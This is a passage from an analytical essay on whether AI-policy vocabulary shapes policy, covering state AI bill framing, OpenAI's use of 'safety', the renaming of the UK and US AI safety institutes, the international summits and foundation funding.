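| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22% | 0.003 |
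| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 4% | 0.733 |

A similar rise in Congress's tweets went with only 2 percent more tweets from the public. But this model compares activity within the same week, so it can't show whose attention rose first. The second model used two weeks of activity by the public, Congress and the newspaper to predict activity in the following week. Public attention again predicted Congress's attention to AI in general and to innovation, but not to ethics or competition. It accounted for about 9 to 10 percent of the variation in how much Congress tweeted about AI.

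Public tweets could come before congressional ones without causing them. Suppose a company releases an impressive AI system on a Monday. People post about it that afternoon, but a senator's office doesn't approve a post until the following week. The public would come first every time this happened, even if the senator would have posted the same thing without seeing any public tweets.

Schiff warns that his results don't prove causation. He also suggests that outside events are a less likely explanation where the influence seems to run mostly in one direction. This argument isn't fully convincing, because the same pattern would appear if the public and Congress were both reacting to the same events and the public reacted faster.

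Schiff found no sign that the public had a special influence on ethics, although advocates of public participation often expect ordinary people to push ethical concerns onto the agenda. His results don't rule out such an influence, because the estimate for ethics was positive and the difference between it and the estimate for innovation (0.20 tweets a week) is smaller than its margin of error. The people who tweet about AI are also an unrepresentative sample of the public. Schiff thinks they are probably more interested in innovation than the academics and campaigners who focus on ethics are.

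Tweets are also only distantly related to legislation. Schiff's study of federal policy documents, *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, found that they paid a striking amount of attention to ethics but still proposed solutions that relied mainly on experts. His dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), describes this attention as partly superficial and often absorbed into worries about innovation and geopolitical competition. Officials can thus adopt the language of ethics without changing their priorities much.

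CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary of research at New York University, reports that state legislators respond to both their constituents and national politicians, and especially to politically engaged partisans in their own state. If so, a frame could reach a state legislature through these partisans even if most residents had never heard it.

### How AI bills became partisan

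AI began as an unusually bipartisan subject in state politics. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines why, and how that began to change. It combines the survey of 129 legislative offices, conducted from late 2021 into early 2022, with the histories of state AI laws enacted between 2019 and 2022.

Both parties agreed on general statements. Sixty-five percent of legislators thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no detectable difference between the parties, and 96 percent supported careful management of AI. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans chose the view that social and ethical risks were a major concern over the view that innovation mattered more and the risks would be easy to address.

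Agreement was weaker on what the government should do. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats chose formal regulation, but only 38 percent of Republicans did. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight or self-regulation by industry. The sample included only about 43 Democrats, so these percentages are rough, but the gap is large. Democrats made up a third of the sample, compared with 45 percent of all state legislators.

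The laws show a similar pattern:

| Law | Problem that legislators stressed | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Bias at first, then transparency | Public access to documents on software that assesses defendants | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Transparency and privacy | Notice and consent before AI reviews job interview videos | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021 | Racial bias in hiring | Some employers report applicants' race and ethnicity | Some Republicans opposed |
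| Colorado, 2021 | Discrimination in insurance | Insurers test their systems and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Several, including racial discrimination | Limits on facial recognition in policing and schools | Bipartisan |

Idaho is the clearest case of a bill's frame and text changing together. The bill concerned pretrial risk assessment tools, software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. It originally required officials to show that the tools were free from bias, and supporters told a House committee that the tools could introduce racial bias into the courts. One representative denied that this bias existed. A spokesperson for defence lawyers said that the current bail system was the real source of unfairness, and called the bill a "solution in search of a problem".

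The sponsor, Republican Greg Chaney, then argued mainly that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. The bill narrowly got out of committee, and legislators removed the requirement that the state show the tools were unbiased. The version that passed only required public access to information about the tools, so a defendant could find out more about how a tool worked.

The argument moved from bias to transparency and the legal duty changed with it, which seems to support the view that words steer policy. But some people had also doubted that anyone could prove a tool free from bias, which was a practical reason to remove the duty to do so. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, also helped to draft the bill. Risk assessments threaten these companies because courts can use them to release people without bail. The industry kept the same interest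 as its argument changed, and the coalition's director told the committee to require transparency even if it could not solve racial bias.

The histories suggest that the party divisions came before the wording. Republicans and Democrats already disagreed about racial justice and business regulation when legislators wrote these bills. Describing AI as a cause of racial bias connected it to those disagreements, while describing it as a "black box" made it seem like a new problem on which neither party had a position.

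Even this conclusion is tentative, because the bills differed in more than their frames. Illinois' 2021 law, unlike its 2019 one, made employers collect and report data, so a Republican could have supported the 2019 law and opposed the 2021 one regardless of how they were described. In Colorado, ten insurance associations testified against the 2021 insurance bill or asked for radical changes to it, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics supported the facial recognition bill and only two witnesses opposed it. A police chiefs' association asked for a pause on buying more of the technology until rules were in place. Legislators discussed racial discrimination in both years, yet some vocal Republican opponents of the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill.

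Jacobson and colleagues studied only laws that passed, so they could not see whether a frame had stopped a bill from passing. They suggest that vague descriptions of the problem may help a first law to pass, but warn that the resulting agreement can be a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may accept a duty to notify people as a first step, while Republicans may accept it to avoid anything stricter. One Illinois Democrat warned that notification alone could give employers cover for using AI.

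### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

Opinion among local officials changed quickly around the time ChatGPT appeared. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of 524 officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for regulation rose from 56 to 74 percent, far more than chance would produce in samples of this size.

The rise fits the view that events drive opinion, since AI became a major subject of legislation after ChatGPT's release. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before. But the open letter calling for a pause, warnings of extinction and the British government's use of "frontier AI" also came in 2023. Officials encountered the new technology and the new vocabulary at about the same time, so the two surveys can't separate the effects of one from those of the other.

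A majority of local officials already supported regulation in 2022, before "frontier model" became a policy category, and most state legislators who answered the earlier survey wanted to start regulating immediately. The new vocabulary may have strengthened this support or directed it towards different models, but it can't have created it.

### What predicts which bills pass

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have isolated the effect of a frame on an AI bill's text, passage or enforcement, outside legal definitions, where a change of wording can directly change who must comply. The Idaho case comes closest to showing an effect on text. Several recent studies measure the content of bills or what predicts their success, but they don't connect the two in a way that would show a frame's effect.

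In *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, Kim (2025) analysed more than 600 state AI bills. Democrats' bills focused on oversight and reducing risk, while Republicans' bills put more emphasis on school curricula, safety and online content. In a separate analysis, bills were more likely to pass if they had more co-sponsors, or if the sponsor was politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor. Since themes differ by party, a theme could look successful only because the party that uses it controls more states.

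Kim also found four patterns of similar text, including bills reintroduced in the same state and near-copies within a single session. Legislators can therefore repeat language out of routine, and a phrase's appearance in many bills does not necessarily mean that many legislators found it persuasive.

Other studies also point to politics and procedure. In *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, Khan, Akengin and colleagues examined 1,419 state bills from 2017 to 2026 and found that referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, while cross-party alignment mattered most for whether a bill became law. In *Analyzing the passage of state level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found that bills failed more often in richer states. They also argue that states with highly educated populations tend to introduce more ambitious bills, which divide the groups involved.

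The finding about committees suggests that a bill whose sponsor describes it as consumer protection may go to a different committee from one described as technology policy, and so face a different chair and different lobbyists. Jacobson and colleagues describe a broader practice, "subsystem shopping", in which advocates attach an issue to whichever policy area is most favourable. But these studies don't test whether describing the same bill differently would change its committee.

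A bill may also fail for reasons unrelated to how its sponsors framed it. *AI Watermarking* (2026) compares 43 bills and laws about marking or identifying AI-generated content, 32 of them from American states. Most of the rejected bills failed because the legislative session ended, so it would be misleading to count every failure as a defeat for the bill's language.

Evidence from federal agencies is similarly indirect. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources than those from businesses, after accounting for comment length. The study did not measure how agencies used the comments.

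Tran and colleagues also review research on whether comments influence agencies' rules, and the findings are mixed. Some studies find that agencies respond to comments, especially from businesses, while large computer analyses find weak links at best between what people request and what final rules contain. In a study of 854 federal rules, Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. Agencies may mention an argument mainly to show a court that they considered it, so a campaign's favourite phrase could appear in the official explanation of a rule without having affected the rule.

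### How to test the missing link

Researchers could start with chatbot bills. According to Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026), state legislators introduced more than 100 bills on AI companions this year and enacted 14. Most of the new laws build on the same two laws from California and New York, so they share many requirements. Researchers could look for bills with nearly identical duties whose sponsors described them differently, for instance as child safety in one state and consumer protection in another.

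Researchers would need every dated version of each bill, and lobbying records to find out who supplied the wording. In a 2026 report on AI legislation, the ACLU compared bills with model texts, including one from the software company Workday. The same method could show whether a new phrase came from a company, a campaign group or another state. Individual legislators' votes would then help separate the effect of the wording from that of party loyalty.

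Sponsors choose their words strategically, which would complicate the analysis. A sponsor who expects opposition may adopt the most persuasive frame available, as Chaney seems to have done in Idaho. If sponsors of contested bills usually do this, a frame that helps bills pass could still appear in many that fail. The researchers would have to compare bills that faced similar opposition before their sponsors chose a frame.

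There are also probably too few comparable bills. Suppose 14 percent of bills pass under one description and 21 percent under another. A study would need about 460 bills with each description to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, even if the bills were otherwise equal. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, identified 3,124 state AI bills, but a quarter of those only set up task forces, studies or reports. Few of the rest are likely to be close matches for one another.

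An experiment could avoid some of these difficulties. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes an experiment with about 75 legislators in a Southern state. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each legislator four, chosen at random, to see whether the information changed their positions. A framing experiment could give every legislator the same summary of what an AI bill requires but randomly vary whether the briefing called it a child safety bill or a consumer protection bill. Researchers would then record who co-sponsored the bill and how each legislator voted. Legislators talk to one another, so the descriptions would probably spread beyond those who first heard them, making any effect harder to detect.

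The effects of a law's wording on enforcement would take longer to study. Researchers would need to compare laws that impose similar duties but describe the problem differently, using records of which companies an agency investigated, what it asked them and what penalties it imposed. Many AI laws, including New York's amended RAISE Act, are too new for such a comparison.

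## Evidence from researchers and renamed institutes

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) counted words in articles on OpenAI's website to see how the company's public language about ethics had changed. "Safe", "safety" and related forms appeared 64 times in 2022 and 687 times in 2024. These counts also bear on the harder question of whether researchers do different work when the vocabulary changes.

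### Counting words at OpenAI

Wilfley and colleagues collected 424 web articles and 180 publications that OpenAI wrote or co-wrote between December 2015 and July 2025. They grouped related words into 75 concepts and used a program to count each concept by year. They also read the texts that mentioned ethics, to see how OpenAI used the word. These are some of the counts for the web articles:

| Word | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
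|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 16 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| Risk | 0 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
| Policy | 143 | 27 | 20 | 92 | 122 |
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

The paper describes a "five-fold" spike in "safety" in 2023–2024. That fits 2023 if "five-fold" means the count rose by five times the 2022 figure, but by 2024 the count was almost 11 times as high as in 2022.

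These totals don't adjust for how much OpenAI published, and a company that posts twice as many articles will use most words about twice as often. Comparing "safety" with the other eight words in the paper's main table roughly corrects for this. Its share of all mentions of the nine words rose from 33 percent in 2022 to 51 percent in 2024, but it had been 63 percent in 2019, the year OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for training software agents to avoid accidents.

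Counts of the word "policy" present a different problem, because OpenAI's use of the word changed. The raw count was higher in 2017 than in 2024, but the early articles often used phrases such as "policy gradient" from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule by which a software agent chooses its next action. Mentions fell after 2018 and rose again in 2023, by which time OpenAI was increasingly writing about usage policies and policy proposals. Wilfley and colleagues noticed this change because they examined neighbouring words as well as totals.

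OpenAI also used different words for different readers. Some form of "ethics" appeared in 17 percent of the publications but under 4 percent of the web articles, and two of the three papers that used it most had outside co-authors. This suggests that OpenAI's researchers adapted their vocabulary to their audience and collaborators, which fits the view that circumstances influence word choice.

Wilfley and colleagues go further and argue that an emphasis on "safety" favours technical and compliance staff over people with other expertise. That may be true, but they could not test it because they had no data on hiring, budgets or computing power.

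Word counts are a poor substitute for such data. OpenAI tagged 13 news articles "Safety" in 2023 and 10 in 2024, while mentions of the word rose by almost 80 percent. In July 2023 the company created a Superalignment team and promised it a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, but mentions of "alignment" fell that year. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and mentions of "safety" peaked that year. Each mention of the new Safety and Security Committee would have added to the total.

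Labels can also change while the work stays the same. OpenAI first tagged its 2023 article "Planning for AGI and beyond" as "Safety & Alignment" and later as just "Safety". A count based on tags would then include one fewer piece of alignment work, even though the article was already finished.

### Britain replaces "safety" with "security"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said that the institute's work "won't change". The same announcement said the institute would have a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

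Ten days later, Kyle told MPs that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That is only partly right, because the institute's stated goal at its launch in November 2023 was to "explore all the risks", including social harms, as eWeek pointed out. Bias was therefore within its stated remit, even if staff spent most of their time on weapons and cyberattacks.

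The AI Now Institute saw the change, and especially a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, as a turn towards military and security uses of AI. Kyle did stress those links, but he also kept one concern associated more with "safety" than with "security". Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons technology committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this.

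The AI Security Institute's later work fits the letter better than it fits a narrow reading of the institute's name. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. In autumn 2026 its website still described its aim as making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial". The site featured a comparison of open and closed models' cyber abilities, which is a security topic, and the institute's large study of how chatbots change people's political opinions, which is closer to the social harms in the 2023 mission.

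Bias research was the clearest loss, and the minister's instruction is enough to explain it. If Kyle had kept the old name but still said that the institute would not focus on bias, a proposal to study biased hiring software would presumably have got the same answer. He said other programmes in his department would deal with bias, so some of this work may have moved rather than ended.

Kyle also wrote in his letter that the new name brought the institute into line with "public expectations". A name can affect outsiders in ways that a list of projects doesn't show. For example, it might attract applicants from the intelligence services and put off sociologists. Application records from before and after February 2025 could show whether this happened.

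### America drops it too

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their models. NIST reported that the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, said the agreements would help "advance the science of AI safety".

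In February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, NIST staff expected the agency to lose 497 jobs. Supporters of its AI Safety Institute told Fortune (2025) that losing the institute would leave the country less able to spot nuclear and biological risks. A former Commerce Department official told Axios (2025) that being "allergic" to the word "safety" might do little damage at first. The official was more worried that the government would know less about the most powerful models.

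In June, after all this, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre would keep several of its jobs, including making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its new jobs included assessing rival countries' AI systems and the state of international competition, and helping to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad.

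Published work changed in line with this list. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In autumn 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The evaluation follows directly from the instruction to assess rivals' systems, though nobody could have predicted it from the words "standards and innovation".

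Both countries dropped "safety" within four months of each other, which allows a rough comparison:

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New name in 2025 | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Kept in the stated remit | Weapons, cyberattacks, risks from the models themselves | Weapons, cyberattacks |
| Added | A team on criminal misuse | Rival countries' AI, foreign regulation |
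| Yearly budget in 2026 | About $80 million | Up to $10 million |
| Position in autumn 2026 | Still publishing research | No permanent head, no new public reports |

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), the source for the American position, puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) still called CAISI the "AI safety agency" more than a year after it had lost that name.

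The British institute also lost the word "safety" from its name but didn't suffer as the American one did, so the difference probably lies in what each government wanted. The replacement words may also have mattered, since "security" suggests an urgent duty of the state and "innovation" doesn't, but the institutes' funding was unequal before either name changed. Britain had announced £100 million for its institute's predecessor in 2023, while Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024 and the same for 2026.

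The new American name may have protected the work. Officials who disliked "AI safety" could have closed the institute, but they kept it and its testing role. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the change on behalf of an advocacy group as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill to give the centre a permanent basis in law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and briefly proposed $100 million.

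The more acceptable name may have saved the programme from closure, which would be a real effect of a word. This is hard to prove, because nobody knows whether the administration would have closed an institute that kept the old name. National security worries about Chinese models also gave the administration a reason to keep the testers, whatever they were called.

### New terms for research partners

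A change in the US institute's agreements with outside researchers is a stronger candidate for a direct effect of wording. The institute ran a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations that helped it develop tests and standards. In early 2025, before the institute was renamed, NIST sent these partners a revised agreement. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’* reports that the new text removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

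The revision removed tasks as well as terms. The earlier agreement had mentioned developing tools to authenticate content, trace its origin and label it if a machine had made it. The new text omitted this work, so, as with a change to a statutory definition, the new wording changed what a laboratory that had joined to work on labels had agreed to do.

Deleting a term is different from deleting a task, though. Deleting "AI fairness" from a list of skills need not stop anyone from testing for unfair results, and a partner could run much the same test under the heading of "ideological bias". Deleting the work on labels would probably affect research more, because it removes a specific job. Officials could have made that policy change without banning any phrases.

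The partners' later actions are almost impossible to trace. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that the agency had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Some members may have dropped projects, though others may not have had any.

In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and asked its roughly 280 members to sign another amendment. The new goals included promoting American AI technology, but the group's six task groups look much like its earlier work. One develops tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts, and another restarts earlier work on chemical and biological security. A third has "Bias Effects" in its name and will look for solutions to misinformation.

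Deleting the vocabulary of a line of research does not always end the research. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its main guide to AI risk, Brookings reported. Less than a year later, NIST was advertising for partners to work on misinformation. The stated purpose was to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysts, so the topic survived because it had a sponsor the administration liked.

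### From safety to action to impact

The international AI summits dropped "safety" from their titles before the institutes did. Each host chose the summit's name, agenda and draft of the final text, so all three could change together without one causing another.

| Summit | Name | Main subjects | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Mostly severe risks from frontier AI | A declaration warning of possible "catastrophic" harm |
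| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | A broader declaration and company safety commitments |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Seven themes, including skills, science and "safe and trusted AI" | A declaration centred on AI's benefits |

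The summits' agendas broadened as their names changed. Safety was the subject of the whole Bletchley summit, part of one theme in Paris and one theme of seven in New Delhi. Companies' promises changed too, from safety frameworks at Seoul to voluntary commitments by leading developers at New Delhi about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages.

The Seoul summit makes it hard to argue that names alone determined what the summits produced. Its title no longer included the word "safety", but it produced the most specific safety promises of the four. The British government co-hosted it and still wanted such promises. France and India had other priorities, such as public investment and access to AI for poorer countries, and chose titles that reflected them.

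At the Paris summit, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Britain complained that the statement did too little on global governance and national security. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. Kyle renamed his institute three days after the summit ended. Both governments had set their priorities before they settled on the new names for their institutes.

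The scientific report that the Bletchley summit commissioned is better evidence of what happened to researchers. It was still called the *International AI Safety Report* in its 2025 and 2026 editions, published before the Paris and New Delhi summits respectively. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, and a large group of experts kept reviewing misuse, malfunctions and loss of control while the diplomats moved on to other subjects. Fewer ministers may have paid attention to the findings, but Kyle relied on the 2025 edition when he explained why a "security" institute would still study risks from the models themselves.

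### Whether existential risk took the money

Survey experiments found little sign that existential risk distracts the public from present harms. Grants are a more direct test of whether it takes money from groups that work on those harms, because a foundation can't spend the same dollar twice. Talk of extinction increased sharply in spring 2023. Three pairs of grants from two large American foundations, on either side of that date, went to organisations concerned mainly with present harms:

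| Funder and recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation to the Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 | $443,000 |
| Ford Foundation to the Distributed AI Research Institute | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| MacArthur Foundation to AI for the People | $100,000 | $175,000 |

All three rose, and in November 2023 ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. This is good evidence against an immediate collapse in funding, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. Interest in AI of every kind was rising, and these groups might have received even more without the talk of extinction. Foundations can also take many months to approve a grant, so some of the 2023 decisions may have been under way before the spring. On the other hand, some foundations may have given more because they disliked that talk.

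A simple statistical model of Google searches since January 2022 estimated how interest in 14 topics, people and organisations connected with present harms varied with interest in existential risk, after allowing for interest in AI generally. Four of the 14 estimates were distinguishable from zero, two positive and two negative. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3 standard deviations and those for the linguist Emily Bender by about 0.4, while searches about copyright fell by 0.3 and those about "AI ethics" by 0.1.

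The model assumes that nothing apart from general interest in AI affected both kinds of search. That is doubtful, because a single interview with Bender about extinction could raise both. Even a perfect version would measure the effect of the subject rather than the word, because people who searched for existential risk in 2023 had just heard prominent scientists warn about it.

A label could also misdirect research money by making ordinary work look like safety work. Richard Ren and colleagues tested part of this idea in 2024. They gave many language models a general capability score based on standard tests, then checked how closely results on various safety benchmarks followed that score. Results on many of the benchmarks did follow it closely, so a developer could improve its "safety" results by building a more capable model. Ren and colleagues called presenting such gains as safety progress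 "safetywashing".

Suppose a funder sets aside $10 million for safety and spends half of it on a benchmark of this kind. Its accounts will show $10 million of safety research, but $5 million may have paid for progress that companies were going to make anyway. The word "safety" would then have changed who got the money without changing what anyone studied. But Ren and colleagues examined tests rather than grants, so how often this happens is unknown. The overlap can also be legitimate, since a model that understands instructions better may make fewer dangerous mistakes.

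### A change of word alone

In most of these cases, officials changed the word and the policy together. The case that comes closest to changing only the word began in September 2026, when President Trump told the United Nations that his government would replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". A week later, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) ordered federal agencies to use "SI" in place of "AI". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, reports that the State Department had already told diplomats to change every reference in their documents.

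CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name in under two years. The change can't explain the centre's silence, because Congress was already asking in August why it had stopped publishing. According to ABC News, officials have recently been asked to report informally to a White House office too, which could affect their research far more than the new name. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president might bring it more money.

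The new term could still have legal effects. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Someone used to the government's term could take the campaign for a ban on superintelligence as a call to ban all AI, including spam filters.

The order will also complicate studies like the one of OpenAI's website. Uses of "super intelligence" in federal research documents will rise enormously in late 2026, with most of the increase coming from projects that began years earlier.
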